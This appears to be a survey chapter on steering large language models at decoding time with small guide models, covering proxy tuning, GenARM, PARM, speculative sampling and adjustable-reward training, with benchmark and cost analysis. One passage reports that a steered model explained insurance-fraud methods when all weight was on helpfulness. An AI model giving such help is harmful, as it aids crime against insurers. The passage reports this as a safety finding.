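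## GenARM, PARM and proxy tuning, where a small model steers a large one

Controlled Decoding steers a frozen model with a prefix scorer. Proxy tuning, GenARM and PARM steer it with a second language model, which can be much smaller than the frozen one and so take little compute to train.

### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, wanted to adapt models that are too expensive to train or whose weights are private. They take a small model in two versions, before and after tuning, and add the difference between their logits to the logits of the large model:

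s_large + (s_tuned − s_untuned)

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so after normalization the probability of the next token z is

π(z) ∝ π_large(z) · π_tuned(z) / π_untuned(z)

Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the only possible next tokens are "Paris" and "1955". He was born in Paris in 1955, so both tokens are accurate, but only "Paris" answers the question.

| | "Paris" | "1955" |
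|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of tuned to untuned | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Large model, proxy-tuned | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The products are 0.40 · 1.8 = 0.72 and 0.60 · 0.2 = 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row. We divide by the untuned model's probabilities to remove what the small model already predicted before tuning. If the small model wrongly gave New York three times the probability of Paris both before and after tuning, the error would cancel, and the large model's probabilities would determine the choice between the two cities.

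The steering strength depends on a coefficient α, which multiplies the logit difference. In the example, "Paris" gets a probability of 67% with α = 0.5 and 98% with α = 2. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, raising α from 0.2 to 2.0 made answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

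Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had derived the same formula from the tilted distribution in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and called it emulated fine-tuning. As in DPO, a tuned model and its reference model define a reward, β · log(π_tuned/π_ref). Emulated fine-tuning uses this reward to tilt a larger reference model. It normalizes at each token, so the result is approximate.

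The method can separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a larger pretrained model mainly made answers more accurate, while tuning at a larger scale mainly made them more helpful. Steering a large pretrained model with a small tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gain of a large tuned model over a small tuned one.

### How much of the tuning carries over

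Liu and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with two 7B models, the chat model and its untuned version. The table compares the steered model with Meta's 70B chat model.

| Model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Grade-school mathematics | Toxic continuations | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
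| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0% | 85.1% |
| 70B, tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0% | 79.6% |

Proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, averaged over these tests and a multiple-choice one, but only 53% on mathematics. It did better than direct tuning on truthfulness, possibly because changing the weights had damaged some of the large model's knowledge.

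Adding the larger model does not always help much. On one coding benchmark, a 7B model specialized for Python solved 68.9% of the problems within ten attempts. Using it to steer the 70B model raised this only to 70.7%, while a 70B model trained on code solved 89.2%. On a second benchmark, the steered 70B model did worse than the 7B specialist alone. Proxy tuning can also be read as adding the difference between the large and small pretrained models to the specialist, and Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining has little to offer a model already specialized for code.

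Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tested whether the formula can transfer long chains of reasoning, in which a model checks its work and backtracks. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B. Steering raised the 32B model's average score on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks by a relative 21.5%, only 30% of the gain from training it directly. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 32B model scored 14.6% unsteered, 22.5% steered and 45.8% after training. On AIME 2025, it scored 19.2% when steered, barely more than the 18.8% the small model scored on its own.

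Zhang and colleagues then trained the guide with DPO on mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved. This raised the overall gain to 24.2% but lowered the coding score from 54.1% to 52.4%. The guide had learned to correct the large model's mistakes in mathematics, which did not help with code.

### GenARM's autoregressive reward model

Proxy tuning gets its reward indirectly, from whatever tuning did to the small model. GenARM, which Xu, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, introduced, trains the small model specifically as a reward model. GenARM's autoregressive reward model is a language model π_r, and the reward is the log-probability it gives the response:

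r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Each token contributes its own term, so a single forward pass scores every possible next token. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and pushes the total for the preferred response above the total for the rejected one. The loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, so the reward model is not tied to a particular base model. During generation, GenARM combines the two sets of probabilities:

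π(z) ∝ π_base(z) · π_r(z)^(1/β)

Earlier decoders tried to get token-level guidance from ordinary reward models. ARGS applies one directly to unfinished text, although these models are trained only on complete responses. At its usual strength of 1.5, ARGS produced gibberish on longer answers, so Xu and colleagues had to reduce the strength to 0.4. To avoid scoring such short fragments, Transfer-Q first extends each of ten candidate tokens into a longer continuation, which made it about 18 times slower than GenARM.

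Writing the reward as a log-probability does not restrict the preferences it can express. Xu and colleagues prove that adding a constant for each prompt can put any reward function in this form without changing the preferences or the tilted distribution. However, the proof concerns complete responses, whereas GenARM normalizes at each token.

In the three-response example with β = 1, a perfectly trained π_r gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, proportional to exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2). B and C start with the same token, which therefore gets 0.91. GenARM multiplies by the reference probabilities, which gives 0.30 · 0.91 for this token and 0.70 · 0.09 for A's first token. After normalization, 81% of responses start with the shared token, compared with 60% under the tilted distribution. GenARM gives this token too much probability because π_r counts C's high reward in full,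 even though the frozen model would rarely go on to write C.

### GenARM against DPO and earlier decoders

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on a 7B Llama model. GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a tie counted as half a win. CARDS builds a response from short segments that an ordinary reward model selects.

| Method | Score against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% |
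| Transfer-Q | 33.7% |
| CARDS | 41.9% |
| GenARM | 51.4% |

With 300 prompts, 51.4% is effectively a draw. Even so, it is a much better result than token-by-token Controlled Decoding achieved on open models.

The next experiment used one 7B reward model to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared this with training each model separately using DPO. In win rate against the untuned 7B model, GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the frozen model. It also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes while generating one response instead of sixteen.

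GenARM's results were weaker when its answers were compared with GPT-4's. At 70B, it achieved about half of DPO's improvement, or 60% after a correction for response length. With that correction, best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the correction favours, and GenARM beat best-of-16 when they compared the two directly.

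Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM has to spread one preference over all the tokens in a response, so neutral words such as "and" can receive high rewards. They also argue that the large model imitates the small one, which limits it to the small model's abilities. GenARM's formula makes this second criticism plausible when β is small, because the small model, π_r, then outweighs the frozen one. Unlike proxy tuning, GenARM also doesn't divide by an untuned model's probabilities, so the small model's mistaken beliefs can enter the reward.

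LLMdoctor uses nearly the same decoding formula but trains the small model differently. It prompts the large model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and rewards only the tokens whose probabilities differ substantially between the two prompts. It scored 62% against GenARM and 61% against DPO. Without the filter for neutral tokens, the score against DPO fell to 57%, which supports the first criticism. With a 7B guide, the 70B Tulu model reached a length-corrected win rate of 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO.

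### Several rewards at once

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced, trains one full model for each reward and combines them during generation. If each model π_i is the tilted distribution for its reward r_i and the weights add up to 1, then

π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp { [w₁r₁(x,y) + w₂r₂(x,y)] / β }

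The right-hand side is the tilted distribution for the combined reward. MOD applies the product token by token, again as an approximation. With three equally weighted rewards, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that from averaging the three models' parameters. It did worse than retraining for each combination when the rewards were harmlessness and humour. MOD can also give a reward a negative weight. It has to run every tuned model for every token.

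GenARM handles several rewards in a similar way, with a small reward model for each and the large model frozen. Three rewards still require running three reward models, each trained without information about the others. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the reward weights as an input.

PARM attaches a small adapter to the guide. In an ordinary low-rank adapter, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them and computes part of W from the reward weights w:

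adapted weights = original weights + s · B · W(w) · A

where s is a fixed scale. In the experiments, the part that depends on w had only 4 × 4 entries in each adapted matrix, and the rest learned what the rewards have in common. Each training step draws random reward weights and minimizes the correspondingly weighted sum of the preference losses. The guide therefore learns the whole range of compromises in one run.

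Lin and colleagues tested PARM on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 7B guides to steer two sizes of the Alpaca model. Hypervolume measures the size of the range of reward combinations that a method matches or exceeds. The weighted reward is the average of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ over the weights tested, which shows whether users get the balance they ask for. On the 65B model, MOD used small tuned models as guides.

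| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Weighted reward, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Weighted reward, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

GenARM reached better combinations of rewards than MOD, but often not the combinations specified by its reward weights. PARM largely corrected this mismatch. GenARM's small guide models also produced better results when steering the 65B model than the 7B one, so at this steering strength the results depended on the large model as well as the guides.

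With three rewards, PARM needed 1.5 million trainable parameters instead of GenARM's 4.6 million. Generation took 19% less time when a 1.1B guide steered a 7B model. The saving rose to 53% in *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), where 7B guides steered a 13B model and so accounted for more of the computation.

UniARM is a successor to PARM with the same size and speed. It extracts one set of features for all rewards, then rescales and shifts them according to the weight given to each reward. In the two-reward test on Alpaca 7B, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129, compared with 109 for PARM, and a weighted reward of 3.58, compared with 2.75. In the same runs, GenARM's weighted reward was 1.78, more than twice what Lin and colleagues reported for it in a very similar test, so the size of PARM's advantage over GenARM is uncertain.

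### What changes at once and what needs training

All of these controllers can change the steering strength and the weights of known rewards between requests. To reweight the rewards, GenARM changes the exponents on its guide models, and PARM recomputes a few small matrices. Proxy tuning can mix the logit differences from several tuned models, as Mitchell and colleagues did for helpfulness and harmlessness.

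Adjustable preference weights allow settings a developer may not want to offer. When Lin and colleagues asked PARM's steered model how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, it explained several methods when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. A service that lets users choose the preference weights therefore has to limit their range.

Each new reward requires training a new small model. Training a 7B guide for GenARM on one preference dataset took about 3.4 hours, 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model on the same data. If the developer has only preference labels, best-of-N needs a new reward model too, so GenARM is at little disadvantage. But if a scorer already exists, such as a program that checks for invented facts, best-of-N can use it immediately, while GenARM must first use it to label pairs of responses and train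 on them.

GenARM can add a guide for a new reward to its existing ones. PARM costs less to serve, but its guide is trained jointly on a fixed list of rewards, so adding one means retraining the guide on all of them.

Changing the base model may require no training. In the Tulu experiment, one guide steered models of three sizes, though the models all belonged to one family and used the same vocabulary.

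### Access to logits and a shared vocabulary

The decoding formulas need the large model's probability for every candidate token, which API providers often don't supply. Liu and colleagues could get only the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5, and the API could not continue a partial response. They therefore tested proxy tuning on GPT-3.5 only with multiple-choice questions about recent events, where it raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

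The models must also divide text into the same tokens, because a logit for a token in only one vocabulary has no counterpart in the other. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. This let their Qwen guide improve models from three other families, in one case by 25.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

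A byte-level method first released in 2025 can combine models with different vocabularies without approximately matching their tokens. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. For each model, they find the token sequences that fit the text so far and add up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte. Two models that split a word differently can then be combined because both predict the next byte.

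Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, length-corrected win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

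On open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the guide, but on the other two tests it scored more than 20 points above either model alone. The untuned model's 27.8% on general knowledge is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the guide probably helped it use knowledge it already had. The method works only with tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, the most common kind. Generating text byte by byte is also slower than generating it token by token, because an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

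## Shifted speculative sampling and the cost of serving a controller

Running a small guide model takes far less computation than generating the extra responses for best-of-N, but the large model can't choose its next token until the guide has run. A controller's serving cost therefore depends on both the size of its extra models and how often it calls them. The table shows what each kind of controller adds to a response of T tokens.

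| Controller | Added computation | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N − 1 responses and N reward scores | A reward model and N − 1 caches |
| Blockwise selection from N candidates | About as many extra tokens as best-of-N, and a score for each candidate block | A scorer and N − 1 caches for the current block |
| Token-by-token control, one call per token | T scorer calls | A scorer and its cache |
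| Token-by-token control, k candidates per token | k · T scorer calls | A scorer and up to k caches |
| Proxy tuning | T passes through each of two small models | Two small models and their caches |

In Controlled Decoding and GenARM, one call to the scorer rates every possible next token. ARGS and the scorer that Rashid and colleagues trained on truncated responses both need a separate call for each candidate token. Controllers that steer only some tokens can skip many of these calls.

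At two bytes per parameter, a guide with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB of memory, and proxy tuning's pair of tuned and untuned models of that size takes up 28 GB. Caches grow with the length of the response. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 1 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, so generating eight candidates of that length for one user takes about 8 GB, the same as serving one response each to eight users under ordinary serving.

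Calculations on the rewards themselves take almost no time. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt for ARGS on models with eight billion parameters. Reshaping the reward at every token added about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

### Counting operations

A language model uses about two floating-point operations per parameter to process a token. Rashid and colleagues used this rule to estimate how much computation their controller adds when it scores ten candidates per token with DeBERTa-v3-large. The scorer has about 302 million parameters by their formula, and GPT-2 Large has 708 million, excluding the vocabulary tables. Ten scorer calls therefore add 3,020/708, or 4.3 times the computation of the frozen GPT-2 Large. Llama 2 7B is about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large, so ten calls add 0.47 times its computation.

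Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, made a similar estimate for a controller that uses GPT-2 Small to reduce toxic language.

| Frozen model | Controller | Added computation, relative to the frozen model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Rashid and colleagues | 4.3 times |
| Llama 2 7B | Rashid and colleagues | 0.47 times |
| GPT-2 Large | Deng and Raffel | 2.4 times |
| LLaMA 65B | Deng and Raffel | 0.03 times |
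| Any | Best-of-10, without scoring | 9 times |

Deng and Raffel chose a scorer that reads only from left to right. Its intermediate results for earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows, so it processes only the new candidate tokens. For a 128-token response with ten candidates per token, it processes 1,280 tokens, compared with about 82,600 if it had to reread the whole response for every candidate. DeBERTa reads in both directions, so each new token changes its results for all the earlier ones. Rashid and colleagues count only one token of work per candidate, so their estimate is probably too low. Storing earlier results takes memory, though, which Deng and Raffel note reduces throughput.

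### Speculative sampling

FLOPs are a poor guide to waiting time when a GPU serves a single user, because reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The GPU reads all 16 GB of Llama 3 8B's weights to generate one token, but it can score five existing tokens in a single read of the weights. Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPECS* that scoring a passage is therefore much faster than generating it, although both take the same number of FLOPs.

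Speculative sampling uses this difference to speed up ordinary generation. A small draft model proposes the next K tokens one at a time, and the large model, called the target, computes its own probabilities for all K positions in one pass. Let q be the draft model's probability for a proposed token and p the target's. Going from left to right, the software accepts each token with probability

min(1, p/q)

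At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more from the target.

The output follows the target's distribution exactly. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The target gives each a probability of 0.5, while the draft model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The software accepts A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so A appears in 0.8 · 0.625 = 50% of cases. It accepts B every time the draft model proposes it, which is 20% of cases. In the remaining 30%, it rejects A and replaces it with B, which brings B to 50%.

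A poor draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution. This also means ordinary speculative sampling can't steer the output, since it removes any bias the draft model introduces.

### Aligning only the draft model

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the acceptance rule so that the output keeps the draft model's preferences. They fine-tuned a small draft model on preferred responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, then aligned it with DPO. The target model stayed frozen, and serving required no separate reward model.

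Under the ordinary rule, an aligned draft model would also slow generation down. With a 125-million-parameter draft model for OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, alignment reduced the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. Li and colleagues therefore compare the target with the draft model as it was before DPO. Let s be a token's probability under that earlier version and d its probability under the aligned one. The aligned version proposes the tokens, and the software accepts each with probability

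min(1, p/s)

After a rejection, shifted speculative sampling draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, d · (p/s − 1)). The intended output distribution is p · d/s, the same product as in proxy tuning.

A new reward requires training only the draft model, which has half a billion parameters in the Llama experiment. The DPO run fixes the overall steering strength, so the published method, unlike proxy tuning, has no setting to change it between requests. The server has to run the draft model from both before and after DPO, because the acceptance rule also needs the earlier version's probabilities, although Li and colleagues describe the method as using only a draft and a target model.

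### Times and rewards on Llama 3 8B

Li and colleagues timed the method on a single L40S GPU, with responses of up to 128 tokens. A separate seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. TreeBoN searches a tree of response segments, and CARDS resamples segments until their reward passes a threshold.

| Method | Reward | Calls to the large model | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
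| Plain generation | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |
| TreeBoN | 6.44 | 841 | 48.1 |
| CARDS | 6.41 | 791 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 | 86 | 10.7 |

Shifted speculative sampling achieved 69% of best-of-10's gain in reward for 8% of its added time. The paper's headline speedup of 5.4 times is relative to best-of-10. Compared with plain generation, the method was 65% slower on Llama 3 8B and a little over 40% slower on OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B.

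Ordinary speculative sampling was also slower than plain generation on Llama 3 8B, although it called the large model less than half as often. In plain generation, each call took about 51 milliseconds. If scoring several tokens in one call takes the same time, the shifted method's 86 calls would account for 4.4 of its 10.7 seconds. The draft models and other overhead would take the remaining 6.3 seconds, even though each draft model has only one-sixteenth of the target's parameters. Small models are slow for their size, partly because their layers must also run one after another. Faster software for the draft model might remove much of this overhead.

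Li and colleagues do not say whether the ten responses in best-of-10 ran in parallel. The total of 58.0 seconds is 8.9 times as long as one plain response took, which suggests that they mostly ran one after another. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), generating and scoring 16 candidates together took only 2.4 to 3.1 times as long as one. If ten parallel responses took two to three times as long as one on the L40S, best-of-10 would need 13 to 20 seconds. Shifted speculative sampling would still be faster, but by a factor of less than two, and the comparison of computation would not change.

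### Testing the claim of exact recovery

Li and colleagues also present a proof that their method samples exactly from the tilted distribution. The proof assumes that p · d/s adds up to 1 over all possible next tokens. Each of the three distributions adds up to 1, but p · d/s generally doesn't. The question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, with "Paris" and "1955" as the possible next tokens, is a counterexample.

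| | "Paris" | "1955" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, p | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Draft model before DPO, s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Draft model after DPO, d | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Product, p · d/s | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Output of shifted speculative sampling | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Product divided by its sum | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1 |

The draft model proposes "Paris" 90% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.40/0.50, so the output is "Paris" 72% of the time. The draft model proposes "1955" the other 10% of the time, and the software always accepts it. In the remaining 18% of cases, the software rejects "Paris" and replaces it with "1955", the only token with p greater than s. The unhelpful answer, "1955", therefore appears 28% of the time, twice as often as under proxy tuning.

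Dividing the product by its sum before applying the ordinary acceptance rule would correct this. The software would accept "Paris" with probability 0.857/0.90, or 95%, and the output would match the last row. The method would still only approximate the tilted distribution over complete responses, because it would normalize at each token.

The reward scores provide a second test. Ordinary speculative sampling preserves the target model's output distribution, so its average reward should match plain generation's, apart from sampling noise.

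| Target | Plain generation | Ordinary speculative sampling | Shifted speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.14 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.88 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 4.06 |

On OPT-6.7B, the ordinary method scored 1.21 below plain generation, and on OPT-13B it scored 0.72 above. The shifted method's gains over plain generation on these two models, 0.67 and 0.93, are of similar size. On Llama 3 8B, the ordinary method differed from plain generation by only 0.11, and the shifted method gained 0.51. All the figures come from a single run, so noise or an implementation error could explain much of the shifted method's apparent improvement, at least on the OPT models.

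It is also unclear how much the draft model contributed. When the draft model for Llama 3 8B generated responses alone, its average reward was 4.29 before any fine-tuning and 3.75 after DPO. On OPT-13B, Li and colleagues got the best results by raising d to a power below 0.5 in the replacement formula, though the theory requires a power of 1. They attribute this discrepancy to the draft model not matching the ideal aligned one.

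Li and colleagues also compared their method with two publicly available aligned versions of Llama 3 8B. The DPO version scored 4.85 and the PPO version 5.62, against 6.14 for shifted speculative sampling. But neither aligned model beat the unaligned target, which scored 5.63 with plain generation. They are weak examples of what training can achieve, at least by this reward, so the comparison is little evidence of how the method would fare against a model trained for the same preferences.

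### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter and colleagues kept the reward model and used speculation to make candidates cheaper. Their method, Guided Speculative Inference (GSI), builds a mathematical solution one reasoning step at a time. A draft model writes n candidates for the next step, and the large model computes the probability of each without having to generate it. A reward model r that can judge unfinished solutions scores the candidates, and the method adjusts each score for the difference between the two language models:

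adjusted reward = r(x,y) + β · log [π_ref(y|x) / π_draft(y|x)]

GSI picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(adjusted reward/β). This weight equals exp(r/β) · π_ref/π_draft, so if the draft model generates a step more often than the reference model would, the adjustment reduces that step's weight by the same factor. If the chosen step has an adjusted reward below 0.5, the large model generates n new candidates and GSI selects one of those.

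In one solution, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 instead of 5.42. The reward model scored the step 0.998 out of 1, but the step's adjusted reward was 0.148. With β at 0.05, that gap means the large model assigned the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model did. GSI rejected the step, and the large model wrote the correct value.

Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the rejection step, GSI approaches the tilted distribution for each reasoning step as the number of candidates n grows. In their illustration with β = 1, about 201 candidates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. Their experiments used β = 0.05, where the same guarantee requires about 7 · 10¹⁸ candidates. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose, but it gives no useful guarantee at the settings they tested.

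The advertised latency reduction of up to 28% is relative to generating the same number of candidates with the large model. The next table also includes the large model generating only one candidate. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Each time is the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps.

| Method and number of candidates | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Seconds | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Seconds |
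|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 | 58.2% | 3.6 | 67.5% | 13.7 |
| GSI, 4 | 59.5% | 4.6 | 65.2% | 15.0 |
| Large model, 4 | 61.3% | 5.8 | 68.9% | 20.7 |
| GSI, 16 | 60.0% | 8.2 | 66.9% | 33.3 |
| Large model, 16 | 62.1% | 9.9 | 69.4% | 45.1 |

The 28% reduction in time comes from Qwen3 with four candidates, where GSI took 15.0 seconds instead of 20.7. But the large model with a single candidate was faster, at 13.7 seconds, and more accurate. Even with 256 candidates, GSI's accuracy on Qwen3 was only 67.2%. On Qwen2.5-Math, GSI with four candidates was a reasonable compromise between the large model with one candidate and with four, but GSI with 16 was slower and less accurate than the large model with four.

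Each model ran on its own GPU, so GSI needed three GPUs, compared with two for the large model and its reward model alone. If no other requests filled the idle time, the four-candidate runs on Qwen3 occupied about 45 GPU-seconds with GSI and 41 without it.

SPECS, a method by Cemri and colleagues, reverses the order by starting with the large model and switching to the draft model when the partial solution has a high reward. With Qwen models, SPECS reduced latency by up to about 18% compared with selecting steps from the large model alone. With Llama models, it was slower in all nine settings tested. The Llama draft model has only one billion parameters, and the large model generated 78% to 98% of the steps.

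GSI and SPECS let a developer switch rewards immediately if a suitable reward model exists, while shifted speculative sampling first requires a new draft model.

### Serving many users at once

Speculation works best when hardware has spare capacity. With many users, the GPU reads the weights once to advance all the responses together, so arithmetic becomes the main limit. Computation on rejected tokens then takes capacity from other users. Geuter and colleagues cite tests in which EAGLE-2, an advanced form of speculative decoding, had up to 50% lower throughput than the target model alone at larger batch sizes.

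In the Llama 3 8B experiment, shifted speculative sampling produced about 1.5 tokens per call to the large model. If the draft model proposed, say, four tokens each time, the large model would have processed 345 token positions to produce 128 tokens, 2.7 times as many as plain generation. On a fully occupied server, the method could therefore add well over 65% to the serving cost.

The published timings leave this largely untested. Li and colleagues used Transformers, a general-purpose library from Hugging Face. Geuter and colleagues used vLLM, software for production serving, but measured the time per reasoning step, not how many users the system could serve at an acceptable speed.

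### When retraining is cheaper

A controller is cheaper than retraining if the reward changes before its added serving cost exceeds the cost of a training run:

break-even number of responses = training cost / added cost per response

Suppose that retraining takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds, and that a plain response takes 2 GPU-seconds. Best-of-8 generates seven extra responses, which adds 14 GPU-seconds per prompt.

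| Added serving cost | Added GPU-seconds per response | Break-even responses per reward version |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, without scoring | 14 | 257,000 |
| 65%, as for shifted speculative sampling on Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 2.8 million |
| 47%, as estimated for ten scorer calls per token on Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 3.8 million |
| 3%, as estimated for a small scorer on LLaMA 65B | 0.06 | 60 million |

A service that answers 100,000 requests a day and changes its reward every week serves 700,000 responses per version. Retraining would take fewer GPU-hours than best-of-8, which would add about 2,700 a week, but more than a controller with 65% overhead, which would add about 250. If the service kept its reward for a year, the controller would add about 13,000 GPU-hours, and retraining would take far fewer. A developer using best-of-8 could also remove its extra serving compute through distillation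 once the reward had settled.

The break-even point of 2.8 million responses is based on equating added waiting time with added GPU time, which is reasonable only if each request has the GPU to itself. If a busy server used 2.7 times the computation of plain generation, as in the four-token illustration, it would fall to about 1.1 million. Training the draft model would lower it slightly further.

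These thresholds apply to each version of the reward separately. A service that offers 50 combinations of helpfulness and brevity would need 50 training runs if each trained model could follow only one combination. If the service generated 700,000 responses a week, spread evenly across the combinations, each combination would take almost four years to reach 2.8 million responses.

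## LambdaMix and other trained models with adjustable reward weights

A service can offer 50 combinations of helpfulness and brevity without training 50 models. Several training methods let users set the balance between known rewards with each request. The user's reward weights determine which version of the model generates the response, and no reward model runs during serving.

### Low-rank adapters

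Most of these methods rely on low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, the kind of adapter that PARM modifies. With W₀ for a frozen weight matrix and A and B for the adapter's two thin matrices, the adapted weights are

W = W₀ + s · B · A

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with eight rows in A and eight columns in B holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

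*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) used adapters with 6.6 million parameters for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one adapter takes up 13 MB and the model 18 GB. A thousand adapters would need less memory than a second copy of the model.

A developer can add B · A to W₀ before serving, which leaves the computation per token unchanged but commits that copy of the model to one adapter. Or the server can keep the adapters separate and apply a different one to each request, so users with different preferences share the same base model. Two adapters of this size add about 0.15% to the arithmetic, but the slowdown is probably larger because the server must load and multiply many small matrices. Karouzos and Aletras counted stored parameters and training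 responses, but didn't time a server handling many preferences at once.

Switching adapters during a conversation also adds computation. The server computed its cached results for the earlier text with the old adapter, so it has to process that text again with the new one.

### Averaging trained models or training on many weights

The simplest way to get an adjustable model is to average several fixed ones. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (*Rewarded soups*, 2023) train one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, then average the models' parameters in proportion to the reward weights. The result is a single model the same size as each of the originals.

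Averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a bad one, but Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because fine-tuning keeps the networks close to their shared starting point. They prove approximate versions of the result for a simplified case. They tested averaging on LLaMA-7B, using PPO with one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with models trained separately for each balance of the rewards by measuring the area between each method's results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186, respectively.

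Two training runs thus did about as well as many, and the saving grows quickly with the number of rewards. With four rewards, training a model for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would take 286 runs, while rewarded soups needs four.

A later test was less favourable. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, used multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains a separate model for each balance. It learns from helpfulness comparisons and gets the second reward from a reward model. Let m be the preferred response's lead on that second reward, and w the weight on helpfulness. MODPO replaces the βh in DPO's loss with

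[βh − (1 − w) · m] / w

If the network fits the data, this expression equals the response's lead in helpfulness. Solving for βh gives w times that lead plus (1 − w) · m, which is the lead under the combined reward.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness at six reward weights from 0 to 1. For weights in between, they either averaged the two neighbouring adapters or used the nearest trained model. Neither shortcut consistently matched a model trained directly for the target weight. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also averaged the adapters' A and B matrices separately, which doesn't give the same result as averaging the products BA.

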